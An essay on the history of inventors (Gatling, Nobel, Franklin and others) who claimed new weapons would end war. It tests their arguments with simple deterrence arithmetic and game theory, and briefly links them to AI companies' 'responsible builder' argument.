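# Weapon inventors who said their creations would end war, and what the record means for AI

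## Five ways a weapon was supposed to end war

For more than two hundred years, inventors have argued that a new weapon would make war rare, short or impossible. The simplest version of the argument is that governments will give up fighting rather than face a sufficiently destructive weapon. James Henry McLean, a patent-medicine seller in nineteenth-century St Louis who also promoted guns and torpedoes, made this claim bluntly. American Heritage's *Dr. J. H. McLean's Peace-Makers* recounts that his book about these weapons opened with the words "We command all nations to keep the peace."

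McLean is easy to laugh at, but more serious people held the same hope. The historian Alex Roland (2009), in *War and Technology*, finds it in "countless inventors and innovators", and his examples reach back to the seventeenth-century chemist Robert Boyle. The best known are these:

- Robert Fulton, in *Torpedo War, and Submarine Explosions* (1810), offered underwater gunpowder charges, close to what navies now call mines, as "an effectual cure" for war fleets.
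- Richard Gatling (1818–1903) built a hand-cranked rapid-fire gun in 1862 and said, according to a profile on Weapons and Warfare, that a gun doing the work of a hundred men would let the other ninety-nine stay at home.
- Alfred Nobel (1833–1896), the Swedish chemist who patented dynamite in 1867, hoped for a weapon too horrible to use.
- Hiram Maxim (1840–1916) built the first fully automatic machine gun in 1884, and admirers thought it would make rulers hesitate before going to war.
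- Orville Wright (1871–1948), who flew the first powered aeroplane with his brother Wilbur in 1903, expected aerial scouting to put an end to surprise attacks.
- Nikola Tesla (1856–1943), the electrical engineer, announced a particle weapon in the 1930s that he saw, as Hackaday's *Ku-Go* (2023) describes it, as a defensive device for keeping the peace.

Roland calls the record of such hopes "sorry", with the hydrogen bomb as a possible exception. Some companies that build the most capable AI models now make a related argument about their own work.

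### Donne's artillery and Franklin's balloons

The idea is much older than Fulton. On Christmas Day 1621 the poet John Donne, the new dean of St Paul's Cathedral in London, preached there for the first time. (Peter McCullough, in *Volume X* of the Oxford edition of the sermons, takes this from a later remark by Donne.) Donne praised human reason for two inventions useful to the whole world. These were printing and artillery, and he said of artillery that by it "warres come to quicker ends then heretofore" (*Fifty sermons*, 1649). As evidence, he claimed that far fewer men died in war now than in the days "when the sword was the executioner" (*Sermon CXVII*, modernised text, Bible Study Tools).

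Donne gave no figures. He was speaking three years into the Thirty Years' War, which would run until 1648, and McCullough notes how anxious the public was about religious war on the continent. But the artillery was an aside. Donne went straight on to people who use the same gift of reason to cheat in a bargain or seduce a woman, and he compared all of it to gathering pebbles and cockle-shells on a beach. His claim also differs from McLean's. Donne thought that guns made each war shorter and less bloody, which could be true even if there were no fewer wars, and he did not say there would be fewer.

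The American statesman and scientist Benjamin Franklin, in *Experiments with Balloons*, a pair of letters from Passy, near Paris, did make a claim about the number of wars, and he backed it with a sum. He wrote the second letter on 16 January 1784, two months after the first manned balloon flight. Its recipient, as University of Houston's *Franklin and Balloons* explains, was Jan Ingenhousz, a Dutch plant physiologist working in Vienna. Franklin reckoned that five thousand balloons, each carrying two men, would cost no more than five ships of the line, the big warships of the day. That makes an army of ten thousand. No prince could afford to station troops over his whole country, so "ten thousand men descending from the clouds" could do enormous damage in many places before the defenders gathered. Franklin concluded that balloons might "perhaps" convince sovereigns of "the folly of wars".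 (Retellings differ on the price. The University of Houston gives one ship, which is a slip; the engineer Charles Kettering, in *Poor Richard*, a radio talk from the 1940s, gives five.)

Franklin also saw a use in reconnaissance. Another American Heritage article quotes him on sending up an engineer "to take a View of an Enemy's Army", an early version of what Orville Wright would later say about aeroplanes.

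### The five arguments

Such claims, made over two centuries, rest on five arguments. The right-hand column lists the people most closely tied to each, though several used more than one.

| Argument | The claim | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer soldiers | A weapon that does the work of many men will shrink armies and so save lives | Gatling |
| Too terrible | A weapon can be so destructive that nations will refuse to fight | Nobel, Maxim's admirers |
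| Strong defence | A weapon can make defence so effective that attack becomes pointless | Fulton, Tesla |
| No surprise | A machine that reveals the enemy's movements removes the hope of a quick win | Orville Wright |
| Responsible builder | A dangerous technology is coming anyway, so the world is safer if careful people build it first | Some AI companies |

Tesla moved from one of these ideas to another. In a 1935 article for *Liberty* magazine, which TopTenz quotes, he said he had once believed, "like other inventors", that more destructive weapons would stop war, but had since decided he was wrong.

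### The attack rule

All five are easier to compare with a little arithmetic. Suppose a government is thinking of seizing a neighbour's province. Call the value of the province V, the government's chance of winning p, and the cost it expects from the war C, with C in the same units as V. On average the government gains by attacking when

p × V > C

This is the attack rule. If p = 0.6 and V = 100, the expected prize is 0.6 × 100 = 60. If the war will cost 40, the government expects to come out 20 ahead and has a reason to attack. If the war will cost 80, it expects to come out 20 behind and has a reason not to. With these values, it breaks even at a cost of 60.

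The too-terrible argument is about C, the cost of war. If war is dreadful enough, C rises above 60, whatever else is true. The argument is weak because V, the value of the prize, can also be high. If a ruler values the province at 200, his expected prize is 120, and a cost of 80 no longer stops him. How terrible war must be to deter a ruler therefore depends on how badly he wants the prize, which is sometimes very badly.

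A strong defence lowers p, the attacker's chance of winning. With the cost at 40, attacking is no longer worthwhile once p falls below 0.4, even if war becomes no more horrible. In Wright's argument, aerial scouting both lowers p and raises C, because an attacker who can't hide his army is less likely to win quickly and so more likely to face a long war. Small changes in both can be enough. If p falls from 0.6 to 0.5 and C rises from 40 to 55, the expected prize is 50, which is less than the cost, so the attack is no longer worthwhile.

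Gatling's gun also changes C, but in the wrong direction, because sparing its owner's soldiers lowers the owner's cost of war. In the example, lowering C from 80 to 40 turns a government with a reason to stay at home into one with a reason to attack. The gun might still save lives overall, but that depends on how many wars there are as well as how many people each one kills. If each war kills half as many people but wars come three times as often, total deaths rise by half. Gatling's argument assumes that the number of wars stays the same, and the attack rule gives a reason to expect that it won't.

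But the neighbour will usually buy the gun too. Roland observes that states have mostly fought one another with matching weapons. His oldest example is the war chariot, which spread across the Near East from the eighteenth century BCE. States there either adopted chariots or stopped competing, and in 1275 BCE the Egyptians and Hittites sent an estimated 5,000 chariots into battle at Kadesh, with no clear winner. Once both sides have a weapon, p moves back towards its original value. The change in C remains, and its direction depends on whether the new weapon saves more of the attacker's men than it kills.

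Franklin's balloons would make war foolish if every prince had them, but tempting if only one did. If every prince has them, each must expect ten thousand raiders in return for his own, so C rises for everyone. If only one has them, he can land troops almost anywhere for the cost of five ships without fearing a balloon raid himself, so his p is high and his C is low. Franklin told Ingenhousz that there was "no secret in the affair" of building balloons, so he may have assumed that everyone would have them.

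The responsible-builder argument concerns who weighs the three terms and changes none of them directly. It assumes that a careful owner will refrain from attacking even when an attack would be to its advantage, or will use the weapon only to increase what others would lose by attacking. This idea has a long history in the United States. H. Bruce Franklin, in *War Stars* (1988), traced the American belief in a war-ending superweapon from Fulton's submarine to the missile-defence plan that critics nicknamed Star Wars. The astronomer Carl Sagan, recommending the book, pointed to an accompanying belief that Americans, unlike other nations, would not misuse weapons of mass annihilation. Kirkus Reviews (1988) was less favourable and complained that Franklin found significance in everything, down to a 1984 video game, but thought the real cases, including Fulton's, would have been enough to make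 the point.

### Punishment and denial

Deterrence means keeping someone from attacking by making them expect to lose more than they gain. The idea is at least as old as the Roman maxim "if you want peace, prepare for war", which Defense Priorities' *Grand Strategy* (2025) cites as accurate but incomplete. Scholars developed it into a theory in the 1950s and 1960s, mainly to deal with nuclear weapons. They distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens unbearable damage in return, from deterrence by denial, which makes the attack itself unlikely to succeed. In *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (2019), the economist Keisuke Nakao separates them by target, with denial disrupting the attacker's forces and punishment damaging what its civilians value. In the attack rule, denial lowers p and punishment raises C. The strong-defence argument therefore rests on the hope of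 denial, and the too-terrible argument mostly on the hope of punishment.

Punishment works only if the defender is willing to carry out the threat, which is mostly not true of denial. An anchored mine, for example, is a form of denial that goes off when a ship hits it, whatever anyone on shore has decided. In *Deterrence of Cyber Attacks and U.S. National Security*, the political scientist Charles Glaser (2011) therefore adds a fourth part to the three in the attack rule, which is how likely the attacker thinks the defender is to hit back. Suppose the government that expects to gain 60 and lose 40 in the fighting also faces a neighbour's threat of a further 100 of damage in revenge. If it sees a one-in-ten chance that the neighbour will retaliate, the threat adds only 10 to the expected cost, the total is 50, and the attack still pays. At three in ten, the total is 70 and it doesn't. The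 weapon is equally destructive in both cases. An inventor can supply that destructive power, but the probability of retaliation depends on politicians.

Glaser points out that denial can fail when attacking costs next to nothing, because even a poor chance of success may then be worth taking. Suppose that a strong defence cuts p from 0.6 to 0.1. The expected prize is now 10, which won't tempt anyone facing a cost of 40 but will tempt someone facing a cost of 5. Glaser thinks cyber attacks come close to this case, and that a partial remedy is to combine denial with punishment, so that an attacker expects both to fail and to suffer for trying.

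### What leaders believe

Leaders have to do this sum with their own estimates, which can be badly wrong. A government that believes p is 0.6 when it is really 0.3 will attack at a cost of 40, expecting to gain 20, but on average it will lose 10. In an interview quoted by PolicyEd, the historian Victor Davis Hanson says that in the Second World War the Axis powers overestimated their strength and the Allies underestimated theirs. V and C are also matters of opinion, so a leader may be less horrified by a weapon than its inventor is. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) argues that deterrence has to fit the particular opponent, because religion, ideology and political goals all affect what a leader counts as a cost or a benefit.

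James Fearon raises a deeper objection to the attack rule in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. He lists "expected benefits greater than expected costs" among the popular explanations of war and says that it misses the real puzzle. War destroys things, so there is nearly always some settlement that both sides would prefer. If the defender in the example has a cost of 30, the war is worth 60 − 40 = 20 to the attacker and 40 − 30 = 10 to the defender. The province is worth 100, so both would do better with any division that gives the attacker more than 20 and the defender more than 10. Fearon argues that they fail to make a deal either because each side has private information about its own strength or because neither can trust the other to keep the bargain.

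New weapons matter a great deal to the first of these. Suppose the attacker has a secret gun and believes that its chance of winning is 0.9, while the defender, who has never seen the gun, puts the attacker's chance at 0.4. At the old costs of 40 for the attacker and 30 for the defender, the attacker will settle for anything above 50 and the defender for anything above 30, so a deal is still possible. Now suppose the weapon also lowers the cost of war to 15 for each side. The attacker holds out for 75 and the defender for 45, which adds up to 120, and the province is worth only 100, so no deal is possible. The higher the costs of war, the more the two sides can disagree about who would win and still reach a deal, so a weapon that cuts those costs makes a deal harder to reach. Glaser makes a similar point about cyber weapons. Adversaries can't watch them on parade and their owners can't fully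 test them, so the more they matter to the outcome, the more uncertain everyone is about it, and the likelier war becomes.

A weapon can frighten people only if they know about it. Fulton, at least, understood this. In 1805 he blew up a brig off the English coast in front of more than a hundred Royal Navy officers, and he later told Congress it was fortunate for America that they had seen it.

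## Fewer soldiers, fewer deaths: Richard Gatling

Of the five arguments, only Richard Gatling's depends on arithmetic alone, without anyone having to be frightened or outwitted. He made it in a private letter dated 15 June 1877. Marcot's *The Development of The Gatling Gun* identifies the recipient as Miss Lizzie Jarvis, and American Heritage's *Doctor Gatling And His Gun* (2025) quotes the main passage.

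Gatling was living in Indianapolis when the American Civil War began in 1861. He wrote that almost every day he watched troops leave for the front and the wounded, sick and dead come back. Most of the dead had been killed by "sickness and exposure incident to the service", not by the enemy. He thought a fast enough gun would let one man "do as much battle duty as a hundred". This, he reasoned, would make large armies mostly unnecessary, so fewer men would be exposed to battle and disease.

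He wrote this almost fifteen years after he patented the gun, and he had spent most of those years selling it. The journalist C. J. Chivers, in a book excerpt that VPM published as *The Gun* (2010), finds that Gatling repeated the story all his life and that Gatling's business records show he was driven by profit. But the idea wasn't wholly an afterthought, since he had promised in his 1862 patent application a light, rapid-firing weapon that needed only a few men to operate.

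His sales literature argued instead that the gun would terrify the enemy into giving up. In an 1863 text that HistoryNet quotes, he predicted that no troops would stand up to it, because "men will not fight on such terms of inequality". After his death in 1903, *Gatling's Idea of War* in Collier's Weekly credited him with yet another view, that war would cease once it became "too horrible to contemplate". NCpedia's *Gatling Gun* (2006) retells the Indianapolis story as a plan to make war too inhuman to repeat. He may have believed all of these at different times. The letter to Miss Jarvis makes only the argument that fewer soldiers would mean fewer deaths, which is the easiest to check.

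### Deaths from disease

Gatling was right that most of the soldiers who died had died of disease. *Mortality Rates of the U.S. Armies for the Year Ending June, '62*, by the army surgeon J. J. Woodward, covers almost exactly the months Gatling was describing. The Union army lost 67.6 men in every thousand that year, about three-quarters of them to disease (50.4) and the rest to wounds and injuries of every kind (17.2).

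Disease's share of deaths fell as the fighting got worse, though not below half. On the traditional count, about 360,000 Union soldiers died in the whole war, roughly 110,000 of them in action or of their wounds. Disease killed most of the rest. The Confederate figures are much less certain. Historians got the old total of 618,000 for both armies by applying Union death rates to a rough count of Confederate soldiers, and Zeller, writing for History.com, questions the assumption that disease killed men at the same rate in both armies.

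Newer estimates have raised the total without settling how many soldiers died of disease and how many in battle. *New Estimates of US Civil War mortality from full-census records* (Barceló, Jensen and colleagues, 2024) puts the total at 698,000, between the old figure and the figure of about 750,000 that the historian J. David Hacker proposed in 2011. Both studies use census records to compare how many men of military age disappeared between 1860 and 1870 with how many would have died in peacetime. Their totals therefore include veterans who died after the war and civilians who died in guerrilla fighting. Because the census data don't show how each man died, this method can't separate deaths from disease from deaths in battle.

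An army's deaths from disease are roughly the number of men times the yearly death rate times the number of years. Gatling wanted to reduce these deaths by cutting the number of men. At Woodward's rate, an army of 100,000 loses about 5,040 men a year to disease, and an army of 1,000 loses about 50.

But the death rate from disease could also fall. Woodward noted that the British army in the Crimean War of the 1850s had lost 232 men per thousand, more than four times the Union figure, so soldiers' living conditions mattered a great deal. Clean water, latrines and eventually vaccines reduced deaths from disease without armies having to shrink.

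The promise about battle deaths is weaker. Two armies of 1,000 men with fast guns can fire as many bullets as two armies of 100,000 with muskets, but at a hundredth as many men, so each man's risk goes up, perhaps enormously. Battle deaths would still fall, since no more than 2,000 men could die, but by a much smaller proportion than the armies had shrunk.

### Why neither army shrinks

Suppose, though, that Gatling was right about all of this, and that two hostile states each field 100,000 men. With the new gun, one man can do the work of a hundred, so each state could cut its army to 1,000 and keep the same firepower. If both did so, each would save about 5,000 men a year from disease, and neither would be weaker against the other.

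The trouble is that a state can also keep its 100,000 men and give them the new gun.

| | State B keeps 100,000 | State B cuts to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **State A keeps 100,000** | Even fight; each loses about 5,000 a year to disease | A outnumbers B a hundred to one and wins |
| **State A cuts to 1,000** | B outnumbers A a hundred to one and wins | Even fight; each loses about 50 a year to disease |

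If B cuts its army, A wins by keeping its own, and if B keeps its army, A loses by cutting. So A keeps its men whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, and they end up in the top left corner, with the same armies and diseases as before and a hundred times the firepower. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both governments would prefer the bottom right corner, but neither can get there alone. A treaty might get them there if each could inspect the other's barracks, but Gatling didn't propose one.

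The figure of one hundred was too high. An advertisement of about 1864, which Marcot reprints, gave the gun's top rate as 200 shots a minute and its crew as five to eight men. A trained infantryman with a muzzle-loading musket could fire two or three shots a minute, so one gun did the shooting of 67 to 100 muskets, and each member of its crew did the shooting of eight to twenty. But even if the gun let one man do the shooting of only ten, a state that kept its men would still beat one that didn't.

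The example works only if an extra soldier with the new gun still adds to an army's strength, which was certainly true in the nineteenth century.

### Europe's armies from 1870 to 1914

European armies grew during the more than forty years in which governments could buy fast guns. According to *The Armies in 1870* (Wawro, 2009), Prussia could field more than a million men that year if it mobilised fully, while France would have been lucky to raise 400,000. In 1914, France mobilised 3,781,000 men, Germany 4,500,000 and Russia about 5 million, according to History Hit's *10 Facts About Mobilisation and Recruitment for World War One*. France is the fairer comparison, because Germany in 1914 was a bigger country than Prussia had been. The French army had grown more than ninefold.

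Peacetime armies grew less dramatically. German History in Documents and Images' *Strength of the German Army (1890–1914)* lists 422,589 men in the German army in 1880 and 800,646 in 1914. That is nearly double, but the population grew too, so the army's share of it rose by about a quarter, from 0.94 to 1.18 per cent.

The gun is not to blame for this. Wawro attributes the gap of 1870 to recruitment, since Prussia conscripted everyone and France did not. Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, finds that the arms race on land before 1914 was mainly a competition for trained men. France extended compulsory service from two years to three in 1913. Russia gained 350,000 extra soldiers during a Balkan crisis in autumn 1912 by not releasing its oldest conscripts. Equipment of all kinds probably took less than a quarter of Continental army budgets. Machine guns became standard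 after 1905, but armies bought only small numbers of them.

Gatling's idea arguably never got a proper trial, because nobody bought enough guns to replace an army. Generals saw the gun as an addition to the men they had. George Chinn's history of the machine gun, written for the US Navy and available on ibiblio as *Manually Operated Machine Guns*, describes two schools of thought among American officers in the 1860s. One wanted the gun to support the artillery, and the other wanted it to guard bridges and streets. Neither saw it as an infantry weapon, let alone a replacement for infantry. When armies did acquire machine guns in bulk, between 1914 and 1918, the guns were fully automatic and the armies were the largest Europe had ever raised.

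### Gatling's customers

The Army hardly used the gun in the war that gave Gatling the idea, and its Ordnance Department wasn't interested. General Benjamin Butler saw a demonstration in Baltimore and spent $12,000 on a dozen guns. Marcot says that Butler used two of them at Petersburg and others on river gunboats. Marcot dates the gun's first recorded use in battle to May or June 1864 at Bermuda Hundred, north of Petersburg, where Butler's men only fired at some unsuspecting Confederates during a lull. The Indiana Historical Society's *Richard J. Gatling Collection, 1865–1896* (2005) reports that no more than two guns reached the Army by the end of the war, but this may leave out Butler's unofficial purchase. Three other Gatling guns stood outside the *New York Times* building during the draft riots of July 1863, but the crowd stayed away and nobody fired them.

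In October 1863 Gatling sent a description of the gun to a French officer and suggested showing it to Napoleon III. When the French asked to buy one gun for testing, he replied that he would sell them a hundred or none, and they declined. In February 1864 he wrote to President Lincoln that the gun was an act of Providence for putting down the rebellion. Sources disagree about his loyalties. According to American Heritage, he offered the gun to the Confederacy as well, but according to HistoryNet, he opposed slavery and offered it only to the Union. An Army investigation named him as a member of a secret society of Confederate sympathisers, but Marcot considers the allegation unproven.

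His luck changed after the war. On 24 August 1866 the US Army ordered a hundred guns, at a cost of about $178,000, to supplement its cannon. With that endorsement Gatling could sell abroad, and HistoryNet's list of his customers includes Russia, Turkey, China and Japan. Russia and Turkey went to war with each other in 1877, and China and Japan did so in 1894. He had also sent illustrated descriptions of the mechanism all over the world. This was good salesmanship, but it was also the surest way to stop any one army from getting the advantage that might have let it shrink. (Alfred Nobel turns up in this trade. In a letter of August 1873 Gatling complained about the conditions Nobel had set for a contract with the company and discussed Nobel's part in sales to Russia.)

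### Wars where only one side had the gun

The gun did replace soldiers in one kind of war, where the enemy had nothing like it. Captain Ebenezer Rogers, a retired British officer, made the case in *The Gun of the Age* (1872), a magazine article that reads like an advertisement. The Gatling company was secretly paying him as a lecturer. He claimed that the gun exposed three or four men where riflemen would have to expose three or four hundred, and that wherever Britain wanted to withdraw troops from a colony, the gun could "supply the deficiency of numbers". He thought it would have been invaluable in the Indian uprising of 1857 and would soon be indispensable in the colonies.

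He was about right. British forces took Gatlings to West Africa in 1873 to fight the Ashanti, and a war correspondent there recommended treating "a good mob of savages" to "a little Gatling music". The US Cavalry used them against the Cheyenne and other Native American peoples from 1874. American Heritage reports that a single gun killed 473 men in a few minutes in an 1879 fight with the Zulus, though the number is oddly exact. It also reports that in 1882 a force of 370 men with a few Gatlings held the Egyptian city of Alexandria for four days against thousands. According to Chinn, the company's travelling demonstrators sometimes showed what the gun could do by using it to beat off a real charge by a possible customer's enemies.

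Gatling's reasoning held for the British in Egypt. They used a small force in place of a large one, so fewer British soldiers faced battle and fever. But this doesn't count Egyptian or Zulu deaths. By the attack rule, a government that can fight with 370 men should also find more places worth fighting over, though Britain had many other reasons for wanting colonies.

Employers could apply the same reasoning at home. In July 1877, a month after the letter to Miss Jarvis, the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad cut its workers' wages, and strikes spread from there across much of the country. More than a hundred people died. Federal troops took three Gatling guns to the blocked railway yard at Martinsburg, West Virginia, and, according to ExplorePAHistory, got two freight trains out that day without bloodshed.

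On 24 August the treasurer of the Gatling Gun Company, Edgar T. Welles, wrote to John W. Garrett, the railroad's president. The blog Harry's Place (2013) reproduces the letter in full. Welles regretted that the company had been unable to meet the sudden demand during the riots and suggested that Garrett stock up before the next riots. He explained that four or five men could work the gun, and that one gun with enough ammunition "can clear a street or track, and keep it clear". A railroad would need only "a few tried employees" to defend itself. Garrett's reply isn't known.

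Gatling had used the same selling point with Miss Jarvis ten weeks earlier, that a handful of men could now do what had once taken a regiment. A company with a gun and five loyal employees did not need the militia, which a governor had to call out and whose men might hesitate to shoot at their neighbours.

HistoryNet reports that late in life Gatling sometimes regretted the invention because it hadn't deterred war as he had hoped. But he never stopped improving it. In 1893, in his seventies, he fitted it with an electric motor that let it fire 3,000 rounds a minute.

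### Drones and troop numbers in Ukraine

People who favour uncrewed weapons now make Gatling's argument in almost his own words. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech who designed control software for armed robots with US Army funding, included it in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He reasoned that a mission would need fewer soldiers because one soldier could do a job that used to take many, and that robots could take over the most dangerous work. His main argument, though, was that robots might obey the laws of war better than frightened people do. Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist, and Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, made the same point about needing fewer soldiers in the US Army's journal *Military Review* in 2017.

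The war in Ukraine is the first large test, and so far it looks much like the table above. In March 2025 Roman Kostenko, a Ukrainian member of parliament who worked on defence, told the *New York Times* that drones were causing about 70 per cent of all casualties on both sides. Yet both armies had grown. Ukraine had about 200,000 active troops before the invasion of February 2022, and 880,000 in January 2025, according to President Volodymyr Zelensky. Russia invaded with at most 190,000 men, and in September 2025 President Vladimir Putin said it had more than 700,000 at the front.

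These figures come from the warring countries themselves, and nobody outside can check the 70 per cent closely. But the errors would have to be enormous for that growth to have really been a decline.

Drones have spared some soldiers. Ukraine, which is smaller than Russia, has used them to hold long stretches of the front with very little infantry, because men and vehicles moving in the open near the line are soon spotted and hit. In a given stretch of trench, one person with a drone may well do the work of many with rifles. But the front is about a thousand kilometres long, soldiers still have to occupy the ground, and drones need pilots, mechanics, jammers and drivers. Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for drones in 2024. Any soldiers that drones free in one place are needed in another, because Russia has drones too and has not sent its troops home.

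Weapons that need no operator could change this. In the two-state example, a government has reason to keep 100,000 men only as long as an extra man makes its army stronger. If machines one day fight so well that extra men add nothing, either government could send its soldiers home without weakening itself, and Gatling's promise would come true, at least for soldiers. The two states would then compete in numbers of machines. Each would also have less reason to avoid starting a war, because its own army would no longer be at risk, and the people most exposed would be the civilians living where the machines fought.

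## Armies that could destroy each other in a second: Alfred Nobel

In his letter to Miss Jarvis, Gatling promised fewer deaths but did not mention fewer wars. Alfred Nobel hoped for a weapon so destructive that governments would stop fighting altogether. The best-known statement of this too-terrible argument is a remark he made to the Austrian novelist Bertha von Suttner in Zurich in the late summer of 1892.

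### The remark in Zurich

The two had met in 1876, when Suttner went to Paris to be his secretary and left after about a week to marry someone else. Her novel *Lay Down Your Arms* (1889) made her a leader of the European peace movement. In August 1892 she attended a peace congress in Bern, and afterwards she and her husband stayed in Zurich as Nobel's guests. He took them round the lake in an aluminium motor boat. When she admired the grand villas near the city, he said that silkworms had spun all that. She replied that dynamite probably paid even better than silk, but did a good deal more harm. "Perhaps my factories will put an end to war even sooner than your Congresses," he answered. Once two army corps could wipe each other out in a second, he went on, civilised nations would probably be so horrified that they would send their soldiers home. (An army corps had roughly 30,000 to 40,000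 men.)

The source for this remark is Suttner's memoirs, which Project Gutenberg hosts in the 1910 English translation. That edition came out eighteen years after the conversation and fourteen after Nobel's death, and it prints the exchange as dialogue, which few people can remember word for word. National Geographic (2017) presents the remark as something Nobel wrote to her, which makes the evidence seem stronger than it is. Peter Nobel, a descendant of Alfred's brother Ludvig, is more careful in *Alfred Bernhard Nobel and the Peace Prize* (2001), where he reports the remark as hearsay and renders its second half as a question. But the gist is probably right. Suttner had no obvious reason to invent a jibe at her own congresses, and Peter Nobel finds that Alfred's letters to her often expressed his belief in the deterrent effect of modern weapons.

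Suttner is also the source for Nobel's wish for a weapon that would end war, which she recalled from an earlier conversation. She writes that during her week in Paris in 1876, he told her he would like to produce a substance or a machine "of such frightful efficacy for wholesale devastation" that wars would become impossible. The reference publisher H.W. Wilson quotes him as saying "such terrible power" instead, so the exact wording is uncertain. By 1876 Nobel had been selling dynamite for nine years, and he was still wishing for something that could end war.

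The most popular version of Nobel's claim, "My dynamite will sooner lead to peace than a thousand world conventions," is doubtful. It is missing from Suttner's account of the Zurich visit and from the letters that Peter Nobel quotes. In Zurich, Nobel spoke of his factories, which by then made more than dynamite, and he said "perhaps". Someone seems to have turned that remark into a slogan.

Other retellings added whole speeches. *Peace, Perfect Peace!*, a 1955 World Socialist Movement article that draws on a book by Egon Larsen, moves the wish of 1876 to Zurich and has Nobel explain there that war must become as deadly for civilians as for soldiers, and that the right weapon might be bacteria. Suttner's chapter on the visit includes none of this. Nobel may have said some of it elsewhere, but the article also gives November 1895 as the date of a letter that Suttner dates to January 1893, so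 it is unreliable about who said what and when.

### Dynamite, ballistite and Bofors

Nobel grew up around weapons. His father, Immanuel, made naval mines for Russia during the Crimean War and later published a book about them in French. Its title advertised a way to defend ports without expensive fortifications and "avec épargne d'hommes" (with a saving of men), a selling point close to Gatling's. Peter Nobel thinks Alfred most probably wrote the French.

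Dynamite, though, was for mining and building. The Italian chemist Ascanio Sobrero had discovered nitroglycerin in the 1840s and warned that it was too dangerous to handle. Frängsmyr (1996), in *Alfred Nobel*, explains that Nobel made it safer by soaking it into kieselguhr, a porous earth. Workers could knead the resulting paste, pack it into drill holes and even set it alight without an explosion. Only a blasting cap, a small charge that Nobel had also developed, would set it off. Railways, mines and harbours all needed blasting, and dynamite was vital to the St Gotthard tunnel through the Alps. According to Sachs (2024), in *Between Research and Responsibility*, yearly production rose from 11 tons in 1867 to 3,120 tons in 1874. The only use in war that Peter Nobel reports is by the Germans against France in 1870, and that is hearsay.

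Dynamite couldn't be used to fire bullets because it explodes all at once and would burst the barrel. A gun needs a powder that burns quickly but steadily and pushes the bullet out. Nobel made such a powder, which he called ballistite, by combining nitroglycerin with nitrocellulose, and applied for a patent on it in 1887. It was much stronger than the old gunpowder and gave off almost no smoke, so soldiers could keep firing without losing sight of their targets or showing the enemy where they were. Anyone who claims that Nobel's inventions were used in war against his wishes has to account for ballistite, which was a military product from the beginning.

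Nobel also bought Bofors, a Swedish gun factory, in 1894. (Frängsmyr's chronology implies 1895.) He wanted a better place to experiment with guns and explosives than his home in San Remo, Italy. He thought that a country that defends itself needs its own arms industry, and he expected Sweden's, under his management, to compete with those of England and Germany.

Only a year or so earlier, as H.W. Wilson quotes him, he had wished that all guns could be "sent to hell". He wished the same on other arms manufacturers, whom he called evildoers. Peter Nobel accounts for this by saying that Alfred saw himself as an inventor, with different motives from theirs. But once he owned a gun factory and planned to export, he was in the same business as they were, whatever his motives.

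### What the too-terrible argument requires

In the attack rule, the too-terrible argument amounts to raising C, the expected cost of war, until no prize is worth fighting for. Nobel's remark in Zurich is more specific. The destruction has to be nearly instant and fall on both sides. Governments must also know about it before they fight, and the people who decide on war must believe it would happen.

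Speed matters because governments can talk themselves into a slow disaster. The government in the earlier example will fight for the province at any cost below 60, so it would stay at home if it knew that the war would cost 80. But suppose that the war costs 10 a month and the generals promise victory in three months. The government expects a cost of 30, so it attacks. Three months later it hasn't won, it can't recover the 30, and the generals again promise victory in three months for another 30. The expected prize is still 60, so it keeps fighting. After eight months the war has cost 80, though the government never decided to accept that total. If a weapon destroyed both armies in a second, the government would face the whole cost at once.

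Nobel's explosives came nowhere near what he had in mind, which was at least 60,000 casualties in one second. The Spectator's *Invention and War* (1908), an essay sceptical of war-ending weapons, gives figures for the battle of Mukden in 1905, where Russia and Japan both had modern rifles and artillery. The Russians had 30,000 killed and 100,000 wounded, and the Japanese had 52,500 casualties in all. The battle lasted a fortnight, so there was about one casualty every seven seconds.

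The threat was mutual, at least in Europe. The rival armies all adopted smokeless powders, some of them bought from Nobel, so none had the one-sided advantage that Gatlings gave the British in Egypt. But destruction is mutual only if the side that is hit first can still hit back, and Nobel's remark takes this for granted. In Larsen's version of the Zurich conversation, Suttner objects that each nation will try to annihilate the other first. She may never have said it, but it is a good objection. If one army corps can destroy another in a second, whichever fires first may survive, so each has a reason to hurry.

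Governments knew about the new powders, since Nobel had patented his and armies tested them before buying. But nobody could know how a war between millions of men with such weapons would go, so a general could easily expect a short one.

Nobel was also vague about who would be horrified. He said "civilized nations" would recoil, but in the 1890s a few monarchs, ministers and generals decided on war, and few of them would be serving in the army corps that would be destroyed. The Hoover Institution notes that he had less faith in people than the reformers of his day did. Writing to Suttner in 1891, he guessed that ninety-nine in a hundred French readers were "chauvinistically mad" and that the government was "almost in their senses". Yet his argument depended on these people, or their rulers, reacting sensibly to a horror they had not yet seen.

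European nations didn't disband their troops. Leal, in *The Nobel Prizes for the Promotion of Peace*, an article from about 1913 in the children's magazine *St. Nicholas*, counted sixteen million armed men in Europe, a figure that must include reservists. Until 1945, no weapon came close to letting armies destroy each other in a second, as Nobel had imagined.

### Escaping horrors as fast as people invent them

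The Spectator's essayist was answering Colonel F. N. Maude, who had written about a new electric gun that was supposed to throw shells from London to Paris. Neither man still believed that war would become too horrible to fight. "Man's ingenuity in escaping horrors keeps pace with his ingenuity in providing them," the essayist wrote. Soldiers keep their distance when rifles fire further and faster. The new high-speed, nickel-coated bullet made a small, clean wound, and surgeons now had anaesthetics.

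The essayist went further and claimed that casualties in war were falling. As evidence, he compared Mukden with Towton, a battle of 1461 in the Wars of the Roses. At Towton, he wrote, the Lancastrians lost nearly 40,000 men in a few hours, "unless history lies", whereas the losses at Mukden were spread over two weeks. His figure for Towton is probably too high. Reports at the time put the dead of both sides at 28,000, and many historians think even this is too high. Maude had made the same point by saying that a man could expect to live four hours at Marston Moor in 1644 and a fortnight at Mukden.

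Six years later the First World War began, and about nine million soldiers died in it. Yet the essayist's own measure would hardly have reflected the disaster. On the Somme in 1916 the two sides had more than a million casualties in 141 days, or between 7,000 and 9,000 a day. Mukden had about 13,000 a day, but the Somme went on ten times as long. Armies that lose men more slowly can fight for longer, so a soldier's danger over the whole war can rise even as his danger in any given hour falls. Clean bullet wounds didn't help much either, since shell fragments, which carried dirt into the body, caused most of the wounds on the Western Front.

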